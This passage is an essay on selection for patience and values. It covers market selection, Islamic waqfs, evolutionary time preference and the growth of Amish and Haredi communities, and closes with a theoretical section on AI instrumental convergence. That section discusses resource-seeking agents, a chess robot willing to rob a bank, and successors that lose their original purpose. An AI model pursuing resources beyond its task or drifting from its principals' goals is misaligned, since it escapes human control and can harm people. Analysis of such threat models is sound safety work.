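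*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) finds a different exception, in which markets are complete but there is a continuum of traders. In its main example, someone draws a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one white ball, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Skilled traders see the urn before every draw, so they know the true odds. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about the chance of red, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. Everyone has the same discount factor and a utility curvature below 1.

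The skilled traders' share of wealth shrinks toward zero. Some unskilled traders happen to guess whatever fraction of red the draws settle on, so the unskilled group as a whole bets as well as the skilled group. It also saves more, because each member expects an unusually high return on his own guess, and traders with curvature below 1 save more when they expect higher returns.

This weakens selection for patience less than it weakens selection for accuracy. With a curvature of 0.5, Massari's formula implies that the skilled traders' consumption falls relative to the others' roughly in proportion to one over the square root of time, or about 100-fold in 10,000 periods. A difference in discount factors compounds exponentially, so it would eventually outweigh an advantage that grows this slowly.

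### Funds built to last

A patient person can try to guard against spendthrift heirs by leaving wealth to an institution with fixed rules. Under Islamic law, this was usually the *waqf*, an endowment whose income pays for a purpose the founder chooses, in principle forever. The waqf also addressed other obstacles to long-run accumulation. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) explains that founders gained protection from confiscation for some or all of their remaining wealth, usually escaped various taxes, and gained a power over bequests that Islamic inheritance law denied them.

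Cizakca's *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* studies the best-documented sample of waqfs, which were endowments of money in the Ottoman city of Bursa between 1555 and 1823. Only slightly more than 20% of them survived for over a century, according to IslamicMarkets' *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs*, which reports his findings. If the risk of failure was constant, about 1.6% of them failed each year.

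A constant risk of this size would limit patient funds without eliminating them. If they grow two percentage points a year faster than other wealth, and failures transfer 1.6% of their wealth to ordinary owners each year, their share of all wealth would level off at about 20%, by the earlier formula for heirs who abandon their parents' habits. If they grew only one and a half points faster, their share would shrink.

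The risk may not be constant, however. If rulers are more likely to seize wealth when there is more of it, a fund becomes more likely to be seized as it grows. In Egypt, waqfs had removed at least a fifth of the land from taxation by the time Muhammad Ali ruled. He ordered a land survey in 1813–14, which led to much of that land being reclassified as taxable state land, according to IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Crisis*. IslamicMarkets' *Centralization of the Waqf System* describes repeated state takeovers across Islamic history. One explanation it offers is that when the supply of land was fixed, growing private holdings threatened the state's ability to keep the population fed. IslamicMarkets' *Waqfs During The Turkish Republic* reports that under the Republic, government offices could claim schools attached to mosques, and a waqf that wanted to keep the rent had to buy back its own buildings at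 market price.

Funds can also keep their money but lose the values that directed it. A waqf's manager was supposed to follow the founder's instructions exactly, but Kuran reports that managers often got round them. Doing so legally required a court's permission, which Kuran (2013) says encouraged corruption. Strict rules were a problem too, because a fund that can't adapt may become useless, so selection on values fails either way.

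Even if nobody steals or expropriates a fund's assets, it may not grow faster than the economy. If an endowment earns 5% a year after inflation and spends 4%, it grows at 1%, and its share of total wealth falls whenever the economy grows faster than that. In the online debate *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, the essayist Gwern cites Wellington Burt's estate in the United States. By his account, its trustees made only minor payments over almost a century and nobody expropriated it, yet its real value fell from about $400 million to $100 million.

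That debate began with a calculation by Robin Hanson. A fund that earns 2% a year for 12,000 years grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰, so it seems worth starting even if it has only one chance in a thousand of surviving. One commenter replied that a 1% yearly risk of total loss would reduce the chance of survival to about 4 in 10⁵³. The fund's average value would still rise, because 2% growth outpaces a 1% risk, but nearly all of that average comes from outcomes too unlikely for any real fund to expect. If a large number of funds failed independently, a few lucky ones could come to hold most of the wealth, but if there were only a few funds, probably none would survive.

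Gwern concludes from the record of waqfs, temples and monasteries that perpetual funds don't work. He cites the English Church, which owned about a quarter of the country before the Crown seized its land. Philip Trammell replies that if failures are correlated, even a very large number of them can be compatible with a low yearly risk. One revolution can close a thousand waqfs, but it counts as only one event when estimating the risk. This is a fair point, but it does little to help the funds, because a shared disaster leaves no survivors to inherit everything. Another participant argues that expropriation has become much rarer in advanced societies and could become rarer still under a stable world government. Gwern doubts this, and someone else expects the risk to rise as governments grow more powerful and need more money.

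## How reproduction selects for patience

In Becker's model, selection through markets always favours the lowest discount rate. Selection through births depends instead on the number of descendants. It can settle on a discount rate above zero because someone who puts off too much leaves fewer descendants.

### Why an earlier child counts for more

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, begin with a simple case without sex. A mother divides a fixed stock of resources between having children at age one and having them at age two. She survives from one age to the next with probability p, and each extra unit of resources yields fewer extra children than the last. Her descendants all divide their resources as she did. Her line grows fastest if she maximises

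children at age one + (p / λ) × children at age two

where λ is the factor by which the population grows each period. The p appears because she may die before age two. The λ appears because a child born now can have children of its own by the time a later child is born. If the population grows at 1% a year, one child born today counts as much as 1.28 children born in 25 years. The evolved discount rate is therefore the death rate plus the population growth rate.

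Suppose the population is steady, half of all mothers survive to age two, and the number of children rises with the square root of resources. The most successful line spends 80% of its resources at age one. A line that is too patient and spends equally at both ages shrinks by about 4% per period, while one that is too impatient and spends 95% at age one shrinks by 2.6%.

This simple theory predicts more patience than experiments find. The human population barely grew over most of prehistory, and Robson and colleagues cite yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers of 1% for 10-year-olds and 4% for 60-year-olds. But in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Collins writes that measured discount rates are typically above 10% a year.

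### Saving for later generations

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) applies the argument to saving across generations. In its model, the population reaches the largest size the environment can sustain, and the preferences that survive lead people to follow the *golden rule*, the saving rate that gives the highest consumption per person a society can maintain forever. Saving less leaves later generations with too little capital, while the extra capital from saving more produces less than it takes to replace what wears out and equip new people.

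Agents selected in this way act as if they maximised the undiscounted sum of per-person welfare across generations. Each generation gets equal weight, so individuals in larger generations count for less. If each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last, each member of the later one counts two-thirds as much. The discount rate on one person's welfare therefore equals the population growth rate, and is zero if the population is steady. Ramsey recommended impartiality between generations on moral grounds. Here selection produces something close to it without moral reasoning, at least towards one's own descendants.

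Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate a discount rate between zero and a few per cent a year. They also suggested that harsh climates select for work and saving, which might explain why regions with cold winters were the first to escape Malthusian conditions, in which population grows until typical income barely covers subsistence. Collins notes that these regions later became densely populated, so the preferences must have formed among the first settlers and hardly changed afterwards if this explanation is right. He adds that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden rule.

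### Where Rogers's factor of two comes from

Hansson and Stuart assumed that children are genetically identical to their parents. The anthropologist Alan Rogers dropped this assumption in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) and concluded that the long-run real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate should be ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. Hanson's 1997 message mistakenly credited Hansson and Stuart with Rogers's result, a discount of a factor of two per generation.

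Suppose a mother can use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds at the age her mother is today. If the daughter is then as wealthy as her mother is now, and has as many childbearing years ahead of her, an extra unit of resources helps her survive and reproduce as much as it would help her mother today. But a rare gene in the mother has only one chance in two of being in the daughter. A gene for making the investment therefore spreads only if the investment more than doubles. If the population is growing, the investment must also make up for the fact that each later birth is a smaller share of a larger population. The mother's gene breaks even when

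exp(iT) = 2 × exp(nT), or i = ln(2) / T + n

where i is the interest rate, T is the length of a generation and n is the population growth rate. Rogers took a generation of 28.9 years from Taiwanese records for 1906 and assumed no population growth, which gives 2.4% a year. The yearly rate is the same for a grandchild, who has one chance in four of carrying the gene but receives the money two generations later. If children were exact copies of their parents, as in a line that reproduces without sex, the factor of two would disappear and i would equal n, as in Hansson and Stuart's model.

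To derive an interest rate from genetic selection, Rogers assumed that selection had already finished shaping human preferences and that people save or borrow until the market return matches those preferences. He thought n should be the average population growth rate over a long evolutionary past, which was close to zero. The interest rate should therefore stay near 2% even while a population is growing quickly.

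He also predicted that patience would vary with age. Using birth records from 19th-century Utah, he calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit to her survival at about 5.9% a year over a five-year delay but only 3.2% over 20 years. At 20, most of her childbearing is still ahead, so staying alive at that age matters more for her number of descendants than staying alive at 40. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age should discount at about 2% a year.

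### Why 2% does not follow

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accepted Rogers's general approach but not his interest rate. His calculation requires mothers to be exactly at the break-even point, but no single interest rate can put both younger and older mothers there. A woman who gives birth at 20 must wait 20 years for her daughter to reach her present age, while one who gives birth at 30 must wait 30. Doubling an investment takes 3.5% a year over 20 years and 2.3% over 30. At 3%, the younger mother's investment grows only 1.8-fold, so she should make none, while the older mother's grows 2.5-fold, so she should invest more.

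Rogers's measure of a child's value to its parent also treats all children as alike. In Robson and Szentes's example, parents give resources to some children and not to others, depending on the parent's age at the birth. Children who receive more are more likely to survive and reproduce, and ignoring this makes predicted saving too low. The factor of two still matters in their corrected model, but the interest rate also depends on how much resources improve survival at each age. The match between Rogers's 2% and actual interest rates may therefore be a coincidence.

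Sexual reproduction might make people more patient. Robson and colleagues found that it leads parents to spend more on their own survival and less on their children's, because each child has only a 50% chance of inheriting any given gene from a parent. Parents are then more likely to be alive in the next period, which gives them more reason to care about it.

*The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2010) derives discount rates from an organism's whole energy budget. At each age, the organism forages for energy and divides it among reproduction, survival, growth and help for relatives in other generations. Its discount rate comes from the rate at which it could trade energy now for energy later without changing its fitness. That rate can differ between a child who is still growing and an adult who has stopped, so this approach gives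 no reason to expect the discount rate to stay constant over a lifetime.

Evidence on age is limited. *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting* (Lu, Lu and Lu, 2022) found a U-shaped relation between age and discounting among 242 Chinese participants, with the middle-aged being the most patient. This fits Rogers's prediction for young adults better than his prediction that the old would be more patient than the young.

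### Seven centuries of falling interest rates

Galor and Özak (2016) looked for signs of selection in the geography of farming. *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (Stefanski and Trew, 2022) summarises their model as one in which patient people do better economically and so have more surviving children, especially where crops give a higher return on investment. Galor and Özak found that the evidence fits this pattern. But people could also learn patience from farming land that rewards it, so the pattern alone doesn't show that patient farmers had more descendants.

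Stefanski and Trew try to explain the long fall in real interest rates. The global rate fell from 11–12% in the 14th century to 2–3% today, and the return on English land fell from about 10% in the 13th century to 1–2%. Consumption growth was near zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have raised interest rates under the earlier consumption rule. Because rates fell instead, Stefanski and Trew conclude that people must have become more patient.

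Their model divides the world's population into 10,000 dynasties with different discount rates, which children inherit exactly. Children are partly a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them. Over each 25-year generation, the relative size of two dynasties changes by the ratio of their discount factors. Relative to a dynasty that discounts at 5% a year, one that discounts at 4% grows by 27% each generation, or about 800-fold over 700 years.

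Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew work backwards from data for 2000. They match the spread of patience in their model to experiments in Denmark and a global survey, and its average level to returns on shares. They then use the model to estimate how many patient and impatient people there were in 1300. Their figures imply an average discount rate of roughly 14% in 1300 and 6% in 2000. Since 6% is well above the global interest rate today, they compare only the size of the fall with the historical record.

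They isolate the effect of selection by running the model again with a single dynasty and subtracting the result. The ranges below cover three versions of the model, two of which also match historical growth in population, income and life expectancy.

| Measure of the fall | Historical record (percentage points) | Due to selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1325 to 2000 | 6.8 | 6.6 to 7.7 |
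| Along a fitted trend | 10.9 | 6.4 to 7.3 |
| From highest to lowest | 13.7 | 7.4 to 9.2 |

In the published version, Stefanski and Trew (2024) say that selection alone is the key to the decline. The comparison between 1325 and 2000 supports this, but by the other measures selection accounts for only about half to two-thirds of the decline.

Stefanski and Trew find little support for several rival explanations. Without selection, faster growth would have raised interest rates by more than two percentage points. Longer lives give people more reason to save, but life expectancy was flat until the 19th century, and its rise explains less than half a point. They also find that changes in risk can't account for the pattern. Parents teaching their children thrift is harder to rule out, because it could raise patience in every family without patient people having more children. Investment rates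 in Britain rose over the same centuries, as the model predicts, but they would also have risen if patience had spread through teaching.

The model's weakest point is the 27% fertility advantage it gives patient people, which comes from an assumed utility function, not from birth records. The closest check uses English wills from 1585 to 1638, in which richer men left more surviving children. The model's predictions are close to the data for bequests up to five times the median, but the wills record wealth, not patience. The distribution of patience in 1300 is also uncertain. In the model, a dynasty with a discount factor of 0.5 per generation grows 10²⁸ times as much over 700 years as one with a factor of 0.05. Many of the dynasties that supposedly made up the medieval population therefore can't be detected in modern surveys, so Stefanski and Trew have to assume the distribution's shape.

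Exact inheritance is another strong assumption. Brown and van der Pol (2015), in *Intergenerational transfer of time and risk preferences*, found that Australian parents and their children have correlated time preferences, most strongly for the longest planning horizons. But a correlation is much weaker than exact copying. Stefanski and Trew argue that random differences between parents and children would speed up selection, because the children who happen to be more patient multiply. That seems right if children are equally likely to be more or less patient than their parents, but not if they tend to drift back towards the average. By the earlier formula for unreliable heirs, a dynasty that discounts at 4% stops gaining on one that discounts at 5% if about a fifth of its children in each generation adopt the 5% rate and none of the other dynasty's children adopt the 4% rate.

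Rogers's theory also conflicts with this account. If human patience had reached its final level in prehistory, interest rates in 1300 should already have been near 2%, unless something else kept them high. Stefanski and Trew answer that selection can take a very long time to reach its end point. But they then need to explain why hundreds of thousands of years of foraging left people so impatient. Perhaps saving did little for survival before people had crops to store and property to pass on.

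### When patience no longer brings more children

Even if patient people had more surviving children in the past, they may not today. Lee's *An evolutionary perspective on fertility, intergenerational transfers, and fertility decline* (2024) notes that fitness depends on when people have children and how many survive to adulthood, so parents must trade off the number of children against how much they invest in each. When many children died young, spending more on each child could increase the number who survived. Where nearly all survive, spending on a child's education may raise that child's income without adding descendants.

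Average fertility now falls as countries grow richer. Stefanski and Trew reproduce this in their model by making children more expensive for everyone, so patient families still have more children than impatient ones. They find some support in German survey data, where people who describe themselves as patient have more children even after controls for age and income. More patient European countries also have higher birth rates. Worldwide, however, they report a positive link only after adjusting birth rates for the cost of raising children. The adjusted rate measures what parents invest in children, whereas selection depends on how many they have.

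They also cite studies in which unexpected income from fracking and North Sea oil led people to have more children. This suggests that money itself doesn't reduce fertility. But patient people may earn more because they spend longer in education, which can delay having children or leave time for fewer. Delay alone is no disadvantage in a population that has stopped growing. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, having the same number of children later would be an advantage, because a child born in 30 years counts as much as 1.35 children born today.

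If patient people have fewer children, births select against patience even while markets select for it. A patient couple with one well-educated child may leave more capital but fewer descendants than an impatient couple with three children. Patient families could then own a growing share of wealth while becoming a smaller share of the population. Groups that want large families for religious or other reasons could also grow, however patient they are.

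## High-fertility religious communities

The Amish and the Haredim are the clearest present-day case of values spreading because the people who hold them have more children than others do. The Amish are a Christian group, concentrated in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana, who travel by horse and buggy and avoid much other modern technology. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, follow rabbinic authority, live apart from wider society and regard full-time religious study as the ideal for men. Both groups typically have large families and grow mainly through their own children rather than converts.

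### How fast they grow

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. The college says the population doubles about every 20 years, but at the growth rate since 2017, 3.2% a year, doubling would take about 22 years.

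Donnermeyer (2015), in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*, complained that writers often cite a doubling time for the Amish without saying where it came from, and that some estimates count church districts instead of people. The number of districts has grown by 39% since 2017, which would give a doubling time of 19 years, but the average district has also become smaller, so the population has grown more slowly.

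Estimates of the size and growth of Israel's Haredi population differ. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million Haredim, or 12.9% of Israelis. Haredi women have 6.2 children on average, and 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community. After accounting for people who leave and join, Regev and Miletzky estimate that the population grows by 3.45% a year and doubles in about 20 years. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million and put growth at 4.2% a year, which would double the population in 17 years. Regev and Miletzky identify Haredim by matching government records, including school records, and argue that the higher estimates are overstated.

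### Fertility times retention

A group that wins few converts grows from one generation to the next by a factor of roughly

(children per woman / 2) × share of children who stay

The formula divides by two to count only daughters, and it ignores children who die before adulthood. With 6.2 children per woman and 86.5% of them staying in the community, the Haredi factor is 2.68. A generation of 29 years is plausible for women who have their first child at about 23 and their last many years later. If that is the right length, the population grows by 3.5% a year, very close to the growth that Regev and Miletzky report.

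The table projects 1.31 million Haredim forward from 2025 by this formula, with both numbers held constant.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Haredim in 2065 | Haredim in 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 86.5% | 2.68 | 5.1 million | 39 million |
| 5.4 | 86.5% | 2.34 | 4.2 million | 24 million |
| 6.2 | 75% | 2.33 | 4.2 million | 24 million |
| 5.4 | 75% | 2.03 | 3.5 million | 15 million |

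A community's growth depends on how many children are born multiplied by the share who stay, so cutting either by an eighth has the same effect. Either change lowers the projected population by nearly a fifth after 40 years and by well over a third after 100. Regev and Miletzky's own scenarios differ by a similar amount, with 5.1 million Haredim in 2065 if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman and 4.1 million if it averages 5.4.

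The Amish figures are less exact, and the growth rate the formula gives depends considerably on which are used. Five children and 85% retention give a factor of 2.1 and a doubling time of 27 years. Steve Nolt, who directs the college's Amish research centre, gave WYSU (2024) higher figures of six to seven children and nearly 90% retention, which imply a factor of 2.9 and a doubling time of 19 years. Recorded growth lies between these two rates.

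Both groups are far from shrinking. A group that retains 85% of its children needs about 2.35 children per woman to maintain its size, while one that retains half needs four.

A group's share of the population also depends on how fast other groups grow. In Israel, non-Haredi Jews are growing at 1.49% a year and Arabs at 2.34%. If all these rates lasted, Haredim would become a majority in about 118 years, in a country of more than 140 million people, though at least one of the rates would surely change before then.

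### Whether low fertility can last

If children resemble their parents, today's large families should produce most future parents, and fertility should eventually rise again. Several models of this process differ in what they assume children inherit.

*Religion, fertility and genes* (Rowthorn 2011) presents a model in which culture alone determines how many children people have, but a gene makes its carriers more likely to become or remain religious. According to *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, the model also assumes that believers have children only with other believers and that anyone may switch from the belief their parents passed on. In the survey data behind the model, which cover 82 countries, people who attended services more than once a week had 2.5 children on average and people who never attended had 1.6, according to Religion News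 Service.

A gene that predisposes people to religion spreads because its carriers are more likely than others to end up in the religious group, which has larger families. Defection doesn't stop it, since people who leave the religion carry the gene into the secular population. Collins writes in *Heritability of religion and fertility* that the gene reaches most of the population within 20 generations even if half of the religious defect. The predisposition can therefore become nearly universal while religious belief remains much less common.

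The gene is hypothetical, though, and how fast it would spread depends on how strongly it affects belief. Suppose 60% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers are religious. With the survey's family sizes, carriers would average 2.14 children and non-carriers 2.05, an advantage of 4%. If we ignore the fact that children have two parents, the gene would take about 100 generations to go from 10% of the population to 90%.

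Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, leave religion out and treat family size itself as the inherited trait. Estimates from modern populations typically attribute 20% to 40% of the variation in family size to genes, and Collins and Page use 30%. For countries that have already been through the fall to low birth rates, their rule is

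change in fertility per generation = heritability × (size of the average child's family − average fertility)

The bracket is positive because large families produce more than their share of children. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two, but the average child belongs to a family of 2.5. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce, which makes the gap between these two averages exactly one child. So fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation whatever its level. A country at 1.8 would reach 2.1 after one generation and 3 after four. Their median projection for world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion, compared with 11.3 billion under the United Nations' method.

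Collins and Page argue that selection had already largely used up the heritable variation in fertility that existed under earlier conditions. Heritability appears to have been close to zero before modern birth control and modern preferences about family size. These new conditions then gave importance to genetic differences that had previously had little effect. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* describes changes in income, contraception and women's roles as shocks of this kind, from which fertility should recover.

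Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that this argument implies fertility in rich countries should have been rising all along, and over the last half-century it hasn't. Collins and Page do accept that cultural change could speed up or delay the rise.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, give culture a larger role. In Collins and Page's account of the model, people inherit preferences from their parents but copy ways of life from others. A population can keep having large families even if many people would prefer small ones, because nobody has shown them how to live that way. Once somebody does, the new way of life spreads quickly and fertility collapses. Then the minority who still want many children multiply, and fertility recovers. In Arenberg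 and colleagues' reading, decline can last in this model only if people keep inventing new low-fertility ways of life, which doesn't seem far-fetched given how many have appeared since the Industrial Revolution.

Arenberg and colleagues show that a population can shrink even when children closely resemble their parents in fertility. Their model has a high-fertility type and a low-fertility type, and some children of each grow up to be the other. In one example, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four-fifths of the children of high-fertility parents keep their parents' type, and a quarter of the children of low-fertility parents switch to high fertility. The population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility people and loses just over 1% per generation, because each high-fertility woman has on average only 0.96 high-fertility daughters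 (1.2 × 0.8), and the converts from low-fertility families don't quite make up the difference.

The evidence on fertility also favours caution about a rebound. Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 was falling in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, which have about 60% of the world's births. It was also falling in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied, divided by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. The Amish and the Haredim are growing at present, since both have a factor above 2, but these declines mean we can't assume that a group's high fertility will last.

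### Forecasts of a religious or insular future

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that religious people have more children than secular people, that fundamentalists have more than moderates, and that fundamentalist groups in particular retain enough of their children as members to grow. He concluded that the religious share of the world's population would increase.

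*Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Kaufmann's book with what happened next. It accepts his claim about births but finds his claim about retention much weaker. Kaufmann expected the United States to become more religious, but the share of Americans with no religious affiliation kept rising. Evangelical Protestants, whom he expected to grow in number, are declining fastest among the young. He also pointed to Quiverfull, an Evangelical movement that rejects family planning, as a committed core that could grow while less committed believers left. It had only tens of thousands of members, so even if it doubled every 18 years, it would be less than 1% of the country in 2100. The essay therefore looks for signs of wider influence in religious homeschooling, which had stopped growing.

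Religious French people have probably had more children than secular ones for over two centuries, yet France has become one of the less religious countries. The essay treats the Amish and the Haredim as the main exceptions among Kaufmann's examples, and it finds clear evidence of fundamentalists outgrowing the rest of a country's population only in Israel. It still predicts that the world as a whole will become more religious for some decades, mostly because Africa's population is growing while secular East Asia's shrinks.

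Hanson draws a different lesson from the same groups. In *The Insular Fertile Future* he argues that a shared world culture, spread by mass media, pushes fertility down, and that wanting children isn't enough to resist it. The likely winners are groups that are both fertile and insular, meaning they keep their young from wanting to join the dominant culture. At the time, he doubted whether existing groups could do this, since so many of their young people leave.

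He is more confident in *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, where he expects one or more Amish-like cultures to outbreed everyone else, unless general artificial intelligence or an end to ageing comes first. He thinks their rejection of large-scale technology would handicap them less in a shrinking world economy with little innovation. He suggests that anyone who wants to preserve something from present civilisation should put it in a form that such people would want on their own terms.

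One reader replied to Hanson that three hundred million Amish could not all live in small rural communities. They would need to have fewer children or move to cities, where they would mix with the culture they now avoid. This seems to me a serious objection to his forecast. Hanson himself adds that a declining majority might force insular groups to assimilate while they are still small.

### Pressures from inside and outside

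Regev and Miletzky find that Haredi fertility rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 in the years since 2020. They suggest that housing costs, women's careers and cuts to child allowances may explain the decline. Selection within the community should raise fertility. Hasidic women have 7 children on average and Sephardic Haredi women 5.3, so Hasidim should become a larger share of Haredim. But if each stream kept its present fertility and retained the same share of its children, this shift would raise the Haredi average by only about 0.08 children over a generation. Cultural and economic change lowered the average by 1.1 in under 20 years, so in the Price equation, the term for change between parent and child has outweighed the term for selection.

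High fertility can fall a long way within fifty years, as it did among Israel's Arab citizens. Their fertility rose to 6.2 children per woman in 1973 and was higher than that of the Haredim for most of the 1970s, but by 2022 it had fallen to 2.6. A projection based on the 1973 rate would have been badly wrong. Projections of the Haredi share of Israel's population have already come down. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics forecast a share of 32% in 2065, and Regev and Miletzky now expect about 22% or 23% if present trends continue.

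The Haredi way of life also depends partly on financial support from other Israelis. Cahaner and Malach report that 54% of Haredi men have jobs, that a third of Haredi families are poor, and that the average Haredi household pays a third as much in income tax and in social and health insurance as other households. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023, probably because state support for them increased. There are now nearly seven other Israelis for each Haredi, but there would be little more than three if Haredim made up 23% of the population. The same support per Haredi would then cost each other Israeli about twice as much.

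Military service raises a similar problem, because few Haredim serve. All Israel News reports that the Israel Democracy Institute projects Haredim will rise from 23.5% of Israelis eligible for service to 40% by 2050. A state under that pressure may well cut support or stop tolerating exemptions. That could slow Haredi growth, but the Haredi parties now have more power to resist, because their share of the vote rose from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022.

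The Amish depend more on land than on the state. According to the retrospective on Kaufmann, farmland is becoming harder for them to afford, and farming families tend to have more children.

### Which values are spreading

Selection here most directly favours having many children and keeping them in the community, and it may strengthen the tendency to stay over time. A reader commenting on the retrospective cites Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, who argue that the people least suited to Amish life leave in each generation, so those who remain are increasingly inclined to stay. By their figures, the share who leave has fallen from 18–24% to 10–15%. The retrospective's author replies that outside society may simply have become less attractive, and that selection for conformity isn't the same as selection for wanting children. If Amish people have large families because their neighbours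 do, fertility could fall quickly once the community's circumstances change.

There is little sign of selection for financial patience. By Cahaner and Malach's figures, Haredim spend much less per person than other Jewish Israelis, but they also earn so much less that they have only about 9% of their net income left over, compared with 24%. About 11% of Haredim have savings in the capital market, against 28% of non-Haredi Jews. These figures don't show that Haredim have high discount rates, because anyone with a low income and six children would find it hard to save, and raising children is itself a long-term commitment. But they do show that a group can grow without accumulating much capital, as the evidence on patience already suggested.

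Neither group's growth depends on wanting resources for their own sake. The Amish do expand into new areas, and founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026 while none dissolved. According to Elizabethtown College, their reasons include affordable farmland, rural isolation, closeness to relatives and a way out of church disputes. They use land to maintain an Amish way of life, and need more of it as their population grows.

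## How selection can favour resource-seeking without anyone planning it

Amish families want land as a means to something else, and writers on AI usually explain resource-seeking in a similar way. They describe a capable agent that works out that resources would serve its goals, whatever those are, and then tries to get them. This is *individual instrumental convergence*. In *population-level instrumental convergence*, agents that happen to acquire and reinvest resources come to hold most of them, whether or not any agent has reasoned that resources are useful. Both processes lead to a world full of resource-seekers, but they rest on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the other.

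### Agents that work it out

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its search for moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so robbing a bank is as acceptable to it as earning the money. It also has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

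Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the means that would serve their goals. Even a modest goal may not limit what an agent acquires. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that it had really made 32, if it had no better use for them. Bostrom's argument is strongest for an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals. He accepts that acquiring more may not be worthwhile for agents with poorer technology or equally powerful competitors.

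The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have but not sensible to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he models an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that the agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

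This weakens the individual route but doesn't rule it out. Resources often do give their owner more choices later, and Gallow accepts that the two can overlap in particular decisions. But his result means we can't assume most agents with random goals would seek resources.

### A population with random goals

The population route can work even if most agents don't seek resources. Suppose 1,000 agents start with one unit of resources each, and every unit earns 5% a year. The agents have random final goals, most of which give them little reason to accumulate. One of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and gathering resources would delay the delivery. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Other agents reinvest part of their return, and one wants to own as much as it can for its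 own sake.

If all of them keep their goals and habits, the earlier growth formula gives these shares of total resources:

| Final goal | Agents | Return reinvested | Share at start | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a small task, or use few resources | 600 | 0% | 60% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Live more comfortably each year | 300 | 50% | 30% | 27% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
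| Compute as many digits of pi as possible | 99 | 90% | 9.9% | 67% | 89% | 40% |
| Own as much as possible | 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 60% |

At the start, agents reinvest an average of 24% of their returns, weighted by the resources they hold. After a century, that average is 75%, even though no agent has changed its mind. Even if Gallow is right that most agents wouldn't seek resources, those that do would still end up with nearly all the resources.

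The agents that compute pi do well because their goal has no natural stopping point. They spend a tenth of their return on digits now, in case something destroys them before they can spend the rest. The agent that values ownership for its own sake never has a reason to spend anything on another goal. This gives it an advantage of only half a percentage point a year, so it takes about 900 years to overtake the other 99 combined. If growth stopped after 500 years, agents that want resources as a means would still own most of the resources.

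The hoarder's advantage would also disappear if the pi-computing agents were sure of surviving, because they could then reinvest everything and compute the digits at the end. Locust-like values are harder to match. Carlsmith imagines an agent that reaches a new galaxy and burns it to get to the next one slightly faster. An agent that wants to make paperclips would not do this, because it would have no galaxy left to turn into paperclips. Carlsmith leaves open the empirical question of whether waste on this scale would bring more speed.

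### How a means becomes an end

In the table, ownership as a final value spreads only because its holder grows faster. It could also spread if successors copy an agent's behaviour without its reasons. Suppose an AI manager reinvests a foundation's money for decades so it can build hospitals later, and its developers train a successor to imitate its decisions. Those decisions include a lot of reinvestment but no hospital building, so the successor may learn to value reinvestment for its own sake.

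If 1% of successors lose the original purpose in each generation and none recovers it, half will have lost it after 69 generations, even if losing it brings no advantage. If the successors that have lost it grow faster because they don't use resources to build hospitals, selection speeds up the change.

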